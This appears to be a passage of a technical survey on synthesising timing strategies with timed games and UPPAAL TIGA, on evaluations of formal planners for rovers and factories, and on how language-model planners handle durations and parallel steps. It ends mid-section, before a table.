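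A strategy maps each possible history of a run to a controllable action or to "wait." It wins if every run that can occur under it meets the objective. For both objectives, a strategy that depends only on the current state is enough, so the agent needs only the current location and clock readings to follow it. If both sides try to move at the same instant, the environment goes first.

"Never enter Broken" is a safety objective and "enter Done" is a reachability objective. In the database move, whether a run that avoids Broken also reaches Done depends on what happens when an invariant is about to fail. At minute 30, the copy has to end, and only the environment can end it. The original algorithm behind UPPAAL TIGA, published by Cassez, David and colleagues in *Efficient On-the-fly Algorithms for the Analysis of Timed Games* (2005), assumes that uncontrollable actions can only hurt the agent.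 Under that assumption, the environment may never end the copy, so the run stays stuck in Copying and the agent avoids Broken without reaching Done.

The tool itself uses a more natural rule, under which the environment must move if an invariant is about to fail and the agent has no available move. *Controller Synthesis for Parametric Timed Games* (Dahlsen-Jensen, Fievet and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory for this rule and adapts the algorithm to it. Under this rule, the agent can guarantee that the database move finishes.

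An agent can also win a safety game by keeping time from passing a certain point. Suppose the model lets the agent check on the copy as often as it likes. An agent that checks at minutes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on makes infinitely many checks before minute 2, so the run never reaches minute 2 or any later deadline. No real agent can do this, but the strategy counts as safe in the model. Researchers call such runs Zeno runs, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes. The 2007 version of UPPAAL TIGA did not yet prevent them. One remedy is to require that time goes on forever in every run, which Larsen and Zimmermann call time-divergence. Another is for the modeller to set a minimum gap between checks. The database game needs neither remedy because the agent makes only one move.

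### Working backwards from the bad states

The basic method for solving these games is easiest to understand without clocks. *An Introduction to Automatic Synthesis of Discrete and Timed Controllers*, a textbook chapter by Cassez, Larsen and colleagues, defines a controllable predecessor of a set *T* of locations as a location where the agent has an action that ensures the next location is in *T*, whatever the environment does. Let CPre(*T*) be the set of all controllable predecessors of *T*.

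In a reachability game, the algorithm starts with the goal locations *W*₀ and repeatedly adds the locations from which the agent can force its way in:

*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₋₁ ∪ CPre(*W*ᵢ₋₁).

After *i* rounds, the set holds every location from which the agent can reach the goal in at most *i* moves. In a safety game, the algorithm starts with all the safe locations and repeatedly removes those where the agent can't be sure of staying in the set:

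*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ CPre(*W*ᵢ₋₁).

The sets in the first sequence only grow, and those in the second only shrink. Because there are finitely many locations, each sequence eventually stops changing, at a set called a fixed point. This set contains exactly the locations from which the agent can win. It also gives the agent a strategy, which in a safety game is to always pick an action that keeps the run inside the set.

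A timed game has infinitely many states, so the algorithm can't go through them one by one. Instead, it groups clock readings into zones. A zone is the set of all readings that satisfy a list of conditions such as *x* ≤ 5 or *t* − *x* ≤ 34. These conditions have the same form as the limits in a simple temporal network. Software can store a zone as a table of maximum differences between clocks.

The timed version of the predecessor operator must also allow the agent to wait. Cassez and colleagues define it for reachability games as

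π(*T*) = Predₜ(*T* ∪ cPred(*T*), uPred(not *T*)).

The set cPred(*T*) contains the states from which one controllable action leads into *T*. The set uPred(not *T*) contains the states from which one uncontrollable action leads out of *T*. The set Predₜ(*G*, *B*) contains the states from which the run can reach *G* by letting time pass while avoiding *B* throughout. So a state belongs to π(*T*) if the agent can be in *T*, or enter it with one action, after waiting for some time (possibly none) during which no uncontrollable action can lead out of *T*.

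Applying π to a finite collection of zones gives another finite collection of zones, and the process stops after finitely many rounds. For a safety game, the algorithm swaps the players' roles and finds the states from which the environment can force the run into a bad location. The agent wins from all other states.

### Solving the database move

The bad location is Broken. Working backwards from it takes three rounds of removals:

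1. Remove every state in Copied with *x* > 5, since the environment can move straight to Broken. Also remove every state in Switching with *t* − *x* > 34. In Switching, *t* − *x* is the minute at which the switch-over started, and a 6-minute switch-over that starts after minute 34 ends after minute 40.
2. Remove every state in Copied with *t* > 34. Starting the switch-over would lead to a state that round 1 removed, and waiting only makes *t* larger.
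3. Remove every state in Copying with *t* − *x* > 4. In Copying, *t* − *x* is the minute at which the copy started. A 30-minute copy that starts after minute 4 ends after minute 34, in a state that round 2 removed.

A fourth round removes nothing, so the algorithm has reached the fixed point. The run starts in Copying with both clocks at zero, so *t* − *x* is 0 and the agent can win.

Once the copy has ended, the agent is in a winning state exactly when

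*x* ≤ 5 and *t* ≤ 34.

It may start the switch-over whenever both conditions hold. They always hold as soon as the copy ends. If the copy ends at minute *e*, the run enters Copied with *x* = 0 and *t* = *e*, and *e* is at most 30.

The two conditions describe the same safe window as the hand calculation in the first section. The limit in round 3 also matches the cycle of length 4 in the STNU graph, because starting the copy 4 minutes late would use up all the spare time.

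If the agent can't win, UPPAAL TIGA can produce a counter-strategy for the environment as proof. For the database move with the extra notice, the counter-strategy is to let the copy run for 30 minutes if the agent has sent the notice by minute 5, and otherwise to end the copy at minute 10. An operator may find a counter-strategy easier to understand than a negative cycle.

### Searching forwards to save work

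A purely backward search spends time on situations that can't arise. Round 3 worked out what would happen if the copy started at minute 4, although it always starts at minute 0. The 2005 algorithm avoids much of this work by searching forwards from the start of the game and passing results back as it finds them. Such a method is called "on-the-fly" because it builds only the part of the state space that it needs. For a reachability game, it works as follows:

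1. Begin with the initial location and the zone of all clock readings that waiting there can produce.
2. Follow an edge from a set already found, work out the location and zone it leads to, and put the result on a list if it is new.
3. When a set contains goal states, mark them as winning. Then go back to the sets that lead there and recalculate which of their states are winning.
4. Stop when the initial state is marked as winning. If there are no edges left to process and it still isn't marked, no strategy exists.

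The algorithm has to mark parts of a zone, because one zone can contain both winning and losing states. In the database move, the guard *x* ≤ 5 allows the switch-over to start at any time from minute 10 to minute 35. The forward search puts all these cases into one zone for Switching. Runs that started the switch-over after minute 34 lose, and the others win. An algorithm that could only label the whole zone would have to label it losing and would wrongly conclude that the agent has no strategy.

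### What the computation costs

Deciding whether the agent can win a timed reachability game is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that can be solved in exponential time. It provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. By comparison, the best algorithms for plain STNUs run in polynomial time.

Larsen and Zimmermann attribute the amount of computation zone-based methods need to the number of locations, the number of clocks and the largest constant in a guard or invariant. When several machines run side by side, each combination of their locations can become a separate location in the combined model, so the number of locations can grow exponentially with the number of machines.

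Cassez and colleagues tested their algorithm on a production cell, a standard problem in which a two-armed robot moves metal plates from a conveyor belt to a press and then to a second belt. The robot controls when it picks up and releases plates, but not how quickly it rotates, when plates arrive or how long the press takes. The models had 2 to 7 plates and 4 to 10 clocks.

When a strategy existed, the basic algorithm took 34 seconds with 4 plates and ran out of memory with 5. One improvement, discarding any new set that lies entirely inside an old one, cut the time for 4 plates to 0.2 seconds. The version with the most improvements took 12 seconds for 6 plates and 124 seconds for 7. When no strategy existed, that version took 135 seconds for 6 plates and more than an hour for 7. Finding the fastest guaranteed strategy for 7 plates took about 50 times as long as finding any strategy, largely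 because the search can't stop at the first strategy it finds.

Two years later, Behrmann and colleagues reported that the finished tool was over 1,000 times faster on large examples and used about a hundredth of the memory. But if each extra plate multiplies the time by about ten, as the step from 6 to 7 did, a tool 1,000 times faster can handle only three more plates in the same time. By the time of that report, an engineering company had used the tool to design climate controllers for pig and poultry stables.

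Abdeddaïm, Asarin and Sighireanu write in *Simple Algorithm for Simple Timed Games* that the computed strategy is often too large and complicated to load onto the controller that has to run it. They also worry that such strategies are hard to divide among the parts of a distributed system.

### Turning an STNU into a timed game

Any STNU can be written as a timed game. *Using Timed Game Automata to Synthesize Execution Strategies for Simple Temporal Networks* (Cimatti, Hunsberger and colleagues, 2014) gives a translation that produces a game proportional in size to the network. An earlier translation could produce an exponentially larger game.

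The new game always has three locations, however many events the network contains. The agent executes its events in one, the environment executes its own in another, and the agent wins by reaching the third. Each event has a clock that resets when the event happens. Two more clocks measure the total time and the time since the environment last acted. An event has happened if its clock shows less than the total time, and the difference between the two is when it happened.

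Cimatti and colleagues treat the agent's events as uncontrollable moves in a timed game and the environment's events as controllable ones, a reversal they call unexpected. They reverse the roles because timed games order simultaneous moves differently from the standard account of dynamic controllability. In the standard account, if both sides act at the same moment, the agent goes first and the environment may respond immediately. In a timed game, the uncontrollable move goes first. The agent's strategy therefore appears as a counter-strategy, and the paper proves that any winning counter-strategy gives a working strategy for the STNU.

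Tested on 1,028 STNUs, the method produced strategies for 370 and proved that 49 others were not dynamically controllable. On the remaining 609, it reached the 400-second time limit while solving the game. The researchers compiled the strategies to C programs, and simulated executions always took less than 0.0003 seconds.

For an ordinary STNU, the graph algorithms of the previous section are usually a better way to check controllability. The timed game is useful when the computer carrying out the plan has little power to spare, as on a spacecraft, because all the reasoning happens beforehand. The translation can also use more clocks than necessary, as it would for the database move, where it would create six clocks for four events although the game built by hand needs only two.

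Abdeddaïm and colleagues went in the opposite direction and used STNUs as strategies for timed games. They considered games in which the environment chooses only how long tasks take, such as a Mars rover that has 14 hours to drive between sites, take pictures and contact an orbiter. Their strategies can adjust the timing of actions but can't switch to a different action, so they may miss a solution that requires switching. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is NP-complete if the length of the time horizon counts as part of the problem's size. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding them. This is still believed to be easier than solving a general timed game, and the strategies are usually smaller.

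### What timed games can express

Suppose the database copy may prove corrupt when it ends. The agent can then restore a backup onto the new server, which takes 12 to 15 minutes, or abandon the move and leave users on the old server, which is also safe. The rules for the switch-over are the same after a restore as after a copy, so the restore must end by minute 34. Since it can take 15 minutes, it must start by minute 19. A winning strategy is to restore the backup at once if the copy fails by minute 19, and to abandon the move if it fails later.

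This strategy depends on what went wrong and when. In the timed game, the failure is another uncontrollable edge out of Copying, and the two responses are controllable edges. Conditional and disjunctive networks can express some choices, but only over a fixed collection of events. A timed game can contain loops, so it can also describe a task that never ends.

The textbook chapter by Cassez and colleagues describes a juggler who must keep two plates spinning on sticks but can spin only one at a time. A plate stays up for 3 time units after a spin of 1 to 2 units, and for 5 after a longer one. A mosquito sometimes lands on a plate and takes 1 unit off the plate's remaining time, but it then stays away for at least *D* units. Whether the juggler can keep both plates up forever depends on *D*. A server faces a similar problem when it must keep refreshing two leases while interruptions arrive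 at unknown times.

Planners for space missions have long described a problem as a set of timelines, each showing how one component changes over time, together with rules that connect them. A typical rule requires a ground station to be available whenever the spacecraft transmits. These planners could handle uncertain timing, but only if the order of events was known. Timeline-based games remove this restriction. In *Controller Synthesis for Timeline-Based Games*, Acampora, Geatti and colleagues (2024) let the agent control some timelines and the environment control the others. As long as the environment obeys one set of rules, the agent must satisfy another, whatever the environment does and whenever it does it.

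Deciding who wins a timeline-based game is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time grows doubly exponentially, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a problem of size *n*. When *n* is only 5, that is already over 4 billion. Researchers knew this complexity but had no practical way to construct the winning controller. One earlier method relied on steps too impractical to program, and another would have produced an even larger machine. Acampora and colleagues build a deterministic automaton, one with exactly one possible next state for each input, that recognises the plans satisfying the rules. They then use it as the board for an ordinary reachability game. The automaton can be doubly exponential in size. This is the best possible in the worst case, but it is still unclear how large a mission the method can handle.

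### When there is no first moment to act

UPPAAL TIGA produces strategies that contain an instruction to wait until an action becomes advisable and then take it as soon as possible. This instruction can fail for a purely mathematical reason.

Suppose the new server accepts users only when *more than* 1 minute has passed since the copy ended. The agent may then start the switch-over when 1 < *x* ≤ 5. It cannot follow an instruction to start as soon as possible, because there is no first moment after 1 minute. If it starts at *x* = 1.01, for example, it could have started at 1.005, and every other allowed time also has an earlier allowed time before it.

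Dahlsen-Jensen and colleagues found this problem in the strategy that UPPAAL TIGA produces for a small game with one clock, *x*. The agent can move from location L₁ to L₂ and then win, as long as *x* is strictly between 1 and 2. If the run enters L₁ when *x* is 0, the tool's strategy is to wait until *x* exceeds 1 and then move as soon as possible. No run that passes through this state can follow the strategy, because there is no first moment after *x* equals 1. A proof that every run following the strategy will win is of little use if there are no such runs.

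A real program would act at its processor's next tick and would probably win. But the program, not the strategy, determines that timing, and the proof doesn't cover what happens then.

They fix this by making each instruction specify the whole interval in which the agent may act. The agent commits to an action in advance and can take it at any point in the interval. For the server above, the instruction would be "start the switch-over more than 1 minute and at most 5 minutes after the copy ends." If an interval has no upper end, the method adds one by requiring the agent to act within a small time *ε* after the interval opens.

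In the same game, an agent in L₁ when *x* is exactly 2 should also move to L₂, but the environment may then send it back to L₁ and reset *x* to 0. UPPAAL TIGA merges this case with the interval between 1 and 2. With the new kind of instruction, merging them would allow the agent to wait until *x* = 2 every time and loop forever. Dahlsen-Jensen and colleagues therefore keep the two instructions separate, so the loop can happen at most once. They prove that the corrected strategies win, and their method also works when some of the time bounds are unknown parameters.

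The same difficulty can arise in the STNU translation, which requires a positive delay, however short, between an environmental event and the agent's response. In that version of the database move, "start the switch-over as soon as the copy ends" has no earliest permitted moment, but "start it within a minute after the copy ends" works. The translation's correctness proof uses the shortest wait before the strategy's next move, and an "as soon as possible" strategy may not have one.

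### What the certificate says

For the database move, the algorithm proves that no run of the model enters Broken if the agent starts the switch-over while *x* ≤ 5 and *t* ≤ 34. This is a statement about the model's five edges, two invariants and two clocks.

Its assumption about duration is easy to overlook because the game above has no way for the copy to last longer than 30 minutes. The STNU translation makes the assumption explicit by giving the agent an edge that leads straight to a win if the environment exceeds a bound. If the copy is still running at minute 31, the agent has won the game even though the database has not moved.

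The proof also assumes exact clocks. Suppose the agent's clock runs 1% slow. When it shows minute 34, the true time is about minute 34.3, so a 6-minute switch-over started then will finish after minute 40. An agent that starts the switch-over when the copy ends avoids this problem, because it starts by minute 30 whatever its clock shows. Both strategies are certified, but an operator has reason to prefer one that stays away from the edge of the winning region.

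The agent must also be able to observe the current state, including the moment the copy ends, and its actions must take effect without delay. Behrmann and colleagues say that computing a strategy is a much harder computational problem when the agent sees only part of the state. Larsen and Zimmermann study games in which actions take effect late.

Finally, the assumption that the software computed the strategy correctly is the easiest to test. Dahlsen-Jensen and colleagues turn each strategy into a controller, also a timed automaton, run it together with the original game, and check that every combined run reaches the goal. This check can catch a faulty strategy but not a wrong duration bound, because the strategy and the check use the same model.

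## How well has formal synthesis worked on real planning problems?

The database move needs two clocks and leaves the agent one decision. A rover that has to visit several sites, photograph each one and transmit the pictures needs more clocks and has more decisions to make, and a planner must first work out which actions the rover should take. Researchers have tested synthesis on problems like this since the 2000s, mostly with models of rovers, spacecraft and factories.

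### A planner against a game solver

*Planning Robust Temporal Plans* (Abdeddaïm, Asarin and colleagues, 2007) compared the planner IxTeT with the game solver UPPAAL TIGA. Part of the team already used IxTeT on its mobile robots and wanted to improve it.

The test problem was a Mars rover that has to photograph several places and send the pictures to an orbiter while the orbiter is in view. The rover's cameras must point forward while it drives and down while it takes a picture, and it must stand still to take pictures or transmit. Each picture takes 2 to 4 time units, and driving and transmitting also take uncertain amounts of time.

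The two programs search very differently. IxTeT starts with an incomplete plan and repairs its flaws one by one. A flaw can be a conflict between two steps or a condition that nothing in the plan brings about. A repair adds a new step, a time limit or a link to an existing step. If the plan's STNU stops being dynamically controllable, IxTeT goes back and tries another repair. UPPAAL TIGA searches the states of a timed game, as described in the previous section.

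To compare them, the researchers translated IxTeT problems into timed games. Each feature of the rover, such as camera direction, becomes a variable with a lock, so only one task can change it at a time. Each task becomes a small timed automaton with its own clock. A mission with four pictures and two transmissions produced a game with 31 locations, 28 edges, 35 variables and 11 clocks.

The translation loses some information about driving. IxTeT can calculate a drive's duration from its distance and a speed between 0.13 and 0.25, so a drive of length 4 takes about 16 to 31 time units. A timed game can compare a clock only with constants, so the researchers had to choose a fixed set of sites and calculate the shortest and longest drive times between each pair in advance.

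In other ways, timed games can express more than IxTeT. A task that repeats every 5 minutes for an hour is a single loop in a timed game but 12 separate tasks in IxTeT. A timed game also lets the environment choose both what happens next and when. In one example, a robot museum guide spends 15 to 20 minutes on a first picture. The visitors then take up to 3 minutes to choose between a second picture, which takes 7 to 10 minutes, and a third, which takes 5 to 6. The whole visit must last 20 to 25 minutes. If the guide controls how long it talks, it must spend exactly 15 minutes on the first picture, because the visitors may take 3 minutes to choose the second, which takes at least 7 more and brings the visit to the 25-minute limit. IxTeT can't represent this problem because each of its tasks has only one outcome.

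Another example shows the value of a strategy that can respond to when an event happens. A photographer is waiting for a film star who will leave a hotel between 5 and 10 in the evening. The photograph can go out by 8 for one edition or after 11 for another, and the editor wants it as soon as possible. UPPAAL TIGA's strategy is to send it at once if the star appears by 8, and otherwise to wait until 11. An STNU can't express the choice between the two time windows. IxTeT can solve the problem only if the request for speed is dropped, and its plan then always waits until 11, even if the star appears at 5.

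IxTeT's plans had advantages too. If two pictures can be taken in either order, IxTeT leaves the order open, while UPPAAL TIGA fixes one. UPPAAL TIGA also produced strategies in which the rover needlessly moved its cameras down and back up while waiting for the orbiter. The researchers could prevent this by adding rules about when a camera move is useful, or by giving each move a penalty and limiting the total.

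### How long the two programs took

Abdeddaïm and colleagues ran both programs on a desktop computer with 1 GB of memory. They reported solving times only as curves, which stay below 3 minutes for solvable problems with 1 to 8 pictures. On the game with costs, the solver ran out of memory at 8 pictures because it had to distinguish 45 possible values of the total cost. The rules about useful camera moves made the search faster.

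The difference was clearer on problems with no solution. IxTeT ran out of memory at 8 pictures, and its times for smaller problems were plotted on a scale reaching 1,000 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for UPPAAL TIGA. UPPAAL TIGA could use the limit on the mission's total duration to discard large parts of the search early, whereas IxTeT couldn't detect that a partial plan had no solution and had to explore every possibility. Finding out quickly that a problem has no solution is useful when a robot has to replan after a failure, because it can then drop a goal and try again.

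The researchers did not judge either approach better overall. Executing a UPPAAL TIGA strategy takes less computation than executing an IxTeT plan, because the controller only has to look up the current state. However, the robot can repair an IxTeT plan if something unexpected happens.

### Planning first, then synthesising a controller

In that comparison, UPPAAL TIGA had to choose both the rover's actions and their timing. Another group of researchers let an ordinary planner choose the actions and used UPPAAL TIGA only to control the timing. The planner produces a flexible plan that fixes the order of activities for each part of the machine but gives a range of times for when each activity gives way to the next.

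Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (*Flexible Plan Verification*, 2009) tested whether UPPAAL TIGA could check such plans quickly. Their example was a spacecraft that must do science when it is closest to a planet, do maintenance when it is farthest away, and communicate when a ground station is available. They took plans with fixed times, replaced some of them with intervals, and checked whether the resulting plans were dynamically controllable. Checks took about 35 to 52 milliseconds on average for plans of up to 35 time points.

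The times hardly changed as the plans grew or the intervals widened, so the plans were probably too small to show where the method breaks down. One table also lists plans of 10 time points with 12, 15 or 18 flexible points, which doesn't fit the paper's description of the test.

When UPPAAL TIGA finds that a plan is controllable, it also produces a winning strategy. *Generating Controllers for Flexible Plan Execution* (Orlandini, Finzi and colleagues, 2011) used this strategy as the controller. The case study was a rover from a European Space Agency project, with rules similar to those of the Mars rover above. One set of automata follows the plan, and another describes what each part of the rover can do and for how long. A separate automaton, the observer, moves to an error location as soon as the run breaks a rule. To win, the controller must complete the plan without the observer reaching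 that location.

The researchers varied the number of pictures, the number of periods in which the orbiter was visible, and the uncertainty about when each activity would end. They also lengthened the plan's horizon, the period it covers, from 150 seconds for one picture to 550 for five. This table gives their results, in seconds, with up to 20 seconds of uncertainty in each activity:

| Pictures | Horizon | Planning, 1 window | Synthesis, 1 window | Planning, 3 windows | Synthesis, 3 windows |
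|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 250 | 2.3 | 15 | 3.1 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 350 | 2.9 | 186 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 450 | 2.9 | 410 | 27 | 23 |
| 5 | 550 | 4.1 | 923 | 252 | 117 |

With one communication window and five pictures, planning takes 4 seconds, but synthesising the controller takes over 15 minutes for a plan that covers about 9 minutes. A rover that prepared each plan while carrying out the previous one would fall further behind every time. With two pictures, synthesis takes 15 seconds for a plan of about 4 minutes, which leaves plenty of time.

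Adding communication windows makes planning harder but synthesis easier. Orlandini and colleagues explain that a more constrained problem forces the planner to produce a less flexible plan, which leaves the game solver fewer possible runs to examine. In one case with four windows and four pictures, planning took 237 seconds and synthesis took less than one second. The planner ran out of memory on three of the hardest problems before synthesis could begin.

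The controllers could also be large. With five pictures and one window, the strategy had about 6,200 rules and took up 39 megabytes, which could be a problem for a small onboard computer. With four pictures, four windows and 10 seconds of uncertainty, it had 243 rules and took up less than half a megabyte.

UPPAAL TIGA can also look for the strategy that finishes soonest. Orlandini and colleagues concluded that the time saved was too small to justify the extra computation, which is true of the longest plans but not of every plan. With five pictures, one window and 20 seconds of uncertainty, the optimal controller took 27 minutes longer to compute and finished only 11 seconds earlier on average. With one picture, four windows and no uncertainty, it took only a thousandth of a second longer to compute and cut the average duration from 116 to 66 seconds.

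In *Using Validation and Verification Techniques for Robust Plan Execution*, Orlandini, Finzi and Cesta describe adding the method to KEEN, a set of tools for engineers who design planning software for space missions. The paper uses the same measurements, so it is not independent evidence. They conclude that the overhead is acceptable for a planner that looks only a short way ahead. The figures support this for one or two pictures, and for more when the plan is tight.

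Engineers who prepare a plan on the ground may have hours before they send it, so a 15-minute synthesis need not be a problem. The operator of the database move could likewise compute a strategy days in advance. Computing one during the job would be harder. If the copy proved corrupt at minute 17, a restore would have to start by minute 19, leaving the agent 2 minutes to find a new strategy.

### Plans that suit the machine

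A planner's model usually leaves out much of how the machine carrying out the plan works. Platform-Aware Mission Planning, by Panjkovic and colleagues, addresses this by combining a planning problem with a timed automaton of that machine, called the platform. The platform follows the plan's commands but can also make moves of its own between them.

A solution is a single plan that reaches the goal and is both safe and executable for every possible behaviour of the platform. A plan is safe if the platform never enters a bad state, and executable if the platform can accept each command at its scheduled time.

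In their factory example from the first section, a part must cool between two 20-unit work steps, either for 10 units or with a 2-unit cooling action, and the platform may enter a bad state after 50 units. There are three natural plans:

- **Wait for the part to cool.** This is the plan that the verifier rejected in the first section. The platform can accept every command, but it may enter the bad state at 53, so the plan is unsafe.
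- **Start again almost immediately.** The work steps run from 1 to 21 and from 22 to 42, and the process ends at 45. This would meet the deadline, but the part has cooled for only 1 unit at time 22. The platform can't accept the second work command, so the plan is not executable.
- **Use the cooling action.** The work steps could run from 1 to 21 and from 25 to 45, with cooling from 22 to 24 and the process ending at 47. This plan is both safe and executable.

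In the first plan, the second work step always ends after the deadline, no matter how the plan is timed. Two work steps and a 10-unit wait already take 50 units, and the process must start slightly before the first work step because two events can't happen at the same instant.

The cooling action has no effect in the planning model, so a planner that used only this model would have no reason to include it.

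Panjkovic and colleagues contrast their problem with earlier work by Viehmann, Hofmann and Lakemeyer (2021). That work started from a given plan and connected it to the platform using metric temporal logic, which can state requirements on the order of events and the time between them. But it looked for only one platform run that satisfied the requirements. A test like this could accept the first factory plan, because the platform may enter the bad state after 50 units but doesn't have to.

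The plans in Platform-Aware Mission Planning are fixed schedules, and the agent observes nothing during execution. The method therefore can't solve the database move, where no fixed start time for the switch-over is safe.

### One large formula or repeated checks

Panjkovic and colleagues developed two ways of finding such plans. The first puts the whole problem into one formula for an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic conditions. The formula states that a plan with at most *h* events reaches the goal and is safe and executable for every platform run of up to κ*h* steps. If no such plan exists, the method increases *h* and tries again. With κ = 2 and a limit of 6 events, the formula covers platform runs of up to 12 steps.

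The second method separates planning from checking and repeats the two in a loop:

1. A planner called TAMER finds a sequence of events that reaches the goal. It ignores the platform and leaves the exact times open.
2. A checker goes through the sequence one event at a time. At each point, it asks whether some choice of times makes the sequence so far safe and executable for every platform run.
3. If no choice works, the planner must avoid every sequence that begins this way, and the loop starts again.
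4. If the whole sequence passes, the checker's choice of times completes the plan.

In the factory, the loop can rule out "start the process, work, work" for all possible timings at once. If it ruled out only one set of times, the planner could return the same actions scheduled a fraction of a second later.

The researchers tested both methods on variants of the factory and on a rover whose radio goes into standby after 30 time units without a message. To save energy, the rover had to send its messages without waking the radio from standby. Each attempt could use up to 4 hours and 20 GB of memory. The single formula solved 87 problems, and the loop solved 130, taking one to eight rounds on each.

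The loop solved far fewer problems as κ increased, from 63 with κ = 2 to 33 with κ = 3, 21 with κ = 4 and 13 with κ = 5. The method had to consider more moves that the platform might make between commands, even though the plans did not need to be longer.

A small κ takes less computation but can make the guarantee worthless. If the platform can reach a bad state only after more steps than κ allows, the method will never check any run that reaches that state and may approve an unsafe plan.

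### Removing the limit on platform runs

*Generalizing Platform-Aware Mission Planning for Infinite-State Timed Transition Systems*, a sequel by Panjkovic, Cimatti and colleagues, also from 2025, removes this limit and covers platform runs of any length. Its method also allows the platform model to include quantities such as position and weight, and safety rules to compare these with the planner's own variables.

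The paper illustrates this with a truck that must take two packages from position 0 to position 200. In the planning model, any drive between the two positions succeeds if it lasts 100 to 500 time units. On the platform, the distance covered is the drive time divided by the truck's total weight. The empty truck weighs 1, and each package adds 1.

If the truck carries one package and drives for 200 units, the planning model places it at 200 when it has reached only 100. A rule that the two positions must match when the truck unloads catches this mistake. The drive needs 400 units with one package and would need 600 with both, which is over the limit. The paper's solution makes two trips, carrying one package each time.

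The new method keeps the loop but replaces the checker with a model checker, which can prove that no run of the combined plan and platform, of any length, reaches a bad state. If the model checker finds a run that does, the method removes all the timings that would allow the same sequence of moves. It repeats this until every remaining timing is safe or none is left.

To make the older methods' plans valid for longer runs too, the researchers worked out by hand how many moves each platform could make between commands and set κ high enough to cover them. They don't consider this a fair comparison, because it gave the older methods limits that are generally hard to calculate. With these limits, the single formula solved 1 problem and the older loop solved 3, compared with 94 for the new method. With κ = 2, the older methods solved 59 and 79 problems, but some of their plans were not safe for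 longer runs.

Nearly half of the 130 earlier solutions used κ = 2, a setting that is unsound in general according to the sequel. With the correct limits, the older loop solved none of the factory problems and only one of the rover problems, while the new method solved 11 factory problems and 40 rover problems. The new method solved only 3 problems in the version of the factory where the platform enforces the deadline.

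The researchers prove that any plan the new method returns is correct. For the older methods, they also proved that the search would eventually find a solution if one existed and κ was large enough. The sequel gives no such proof for the new method.

### What makes a problem too large

These studies don't identify a single number of clocks at which synthesis fails, because none of them varied the number of clocks alone. Longer missions usually have more tasks, more clocks and more possible orders of events, so the effects of these three factors are hard to separate.

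Suppose the operator in the database example moves ten databases, all starting at minute 0. The moves can share a clock for total time, but each needs its own clock for the current step, which makes 11 clocks. Each move has five locations, so there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations of locations. If the moves are independent, the operator can avoid this combined game by solving ten small games separately. If they share a connection that can carry only one copy at a time, one move can delay another, so the strategy for each move has to account for the others.

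Parallel steps also increase the number of possible event orders. Five independent events can happen in 120 orders. IxTeT avoids some of the work of considering them all by leaving the order open, and the planner in Platform-Aware Mission Planning does so by proposing one order at a time. Panjkovic and colleagues describe an extension of their method that would check every order in which the platform might process commands scheduled at the same instant.

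Synthesis time depends on more than the length of the plan. In the rover experiments of Orlandini and colleagues, synthesis for two 550-second plans with five pictures each took 923 seconds with one communication window and 117 with three. An operator could therefore make synthesis faster by adding limits that the job doesn't strictly need, such as a fixed order for the ten database copies. The added limits might also rule out every safe strategy, so the operator would have to check that one still exists.

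### Models and real machines

All these results come from models run on ordinary computers. Abdeddaïm and colleagues measured how long their programs took to find plans but did not run the plans on a rover. The factory, truck and radio problems are benchmarks that the researchers designed themselves.

Orlandini and colleagues' rover is closer to a real machine, because its rules come from a robotics project and engineers explained the details of the platform. But the researchers tested its controllers only in simulation, running each one 20 times with the uncertain durations chosen at random from within their bounds. In the model, a drive takes between 10 and 30 seconds, so no test included a longer drive.

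## How well do learned planners handle durations and parallel steps?

The solvers in the previous section all start from a formal model written by an engineer. A language-model agent usually gets a description of the job in ordinary words and has to work out which steps can overlap and which must wait. Most tests of this ability use kitchen and household tasks.

### From short errands to a hundred steps

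*Graph-enhanced Large Language Models in Asynchronous Plan Reasoning* (2024) introduced AsyncHow, a set of about 1,600 everyday planning problems that are "asynchronous", meaning that steps take different amounts of time and some can run in parallel. The models tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, did worse as the number of steps and ordering rules grew.

*Robotouille* (2025) moved the problem into a simulated kitchen, where an agent must also keep track of every object's location. When agents first started the subtasks that could proceed unattended, they succeeded in 16% of runs, compared with 6% otherwise. *ParaCook* (2025) added several cooks working at once.

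Zhang and colleagues found these tests too small or too narrow and built three of their own:

- AsyncPlan-XXL has 600 problems with 5 to 100 steps each. Every step has a stated duration, some steps must precede others, and any number can run at once. The shortest possible total time is therefore the length of the longest chain of dependent steps.
- Robo Challenge has 140 cooking problems with limited equipment. A kitchen may have one fryer, for example, or several robots that must share the work.
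- Online Robo Challenge takes the same 140 problems and changes each one two or three times while the cooking is under way.

The study compared three methods. In the first, the language model writes the schedule itself. In the other two, the model is a formaliser, which means it writes a formal description of the problem for a solver to work from. One formaliser uses PDDL2.1, a standard planning language that includes durations, and the OPTIC solver. The other writes a list of steps, durations and ordering rules for CP-SAT, a general constraint solver. Both formalisers could rewrite their output up to three times.

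The table shows the percentage of AsyncPlan-XXL problems that each method solved, averaged over four language models:

| Steps | Direct planning | PDDL2.1 formaliser | CP-SAT formaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96 | 13 | 93 |
| 10 | 83 | 12 | 99 |
| 20 | 70 | 8 | 99 |
| 50 | 19 | 6 | 97 |
| 70 | 17 | 1 | 90 |
| 100 | 5 | 0 | 83 |

The paper gives two starting values for the PDDL2.1 formaliser, both for five steps. The abstract and the plan accuracy table give 13%, but the results section gives 70.5%. The 70.5% seems to count only whether the total time was right, because at every other size the values in its table are within about a point of the total-time scores. For five steps, though, the total-time table gives 60%. Only the 13% is comparable with the other numbers above.

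The averages hide large differences between models. With 100 steps, Qwen3.6 35B A3B planned 20% of the problems correctly by itself, while Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved none. With 20 steps, Qwen solved all the problems and Gemini solved 18%. The CP-SAT formaliser's average was 83%, but GPT-5-mini scored 41% and the other three models scored between 94% and 100%.

### Counting what the translation kept

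A schedule can have the right total time and still break a rule. To find such cases, Zhang and colleagues compared each method's output with the original problem. They checked how many of the ordering rules and goals it contained, and whether the durations and the number of steps were right. These are averages over all the AsyncPlan-XXL problems, in percent:

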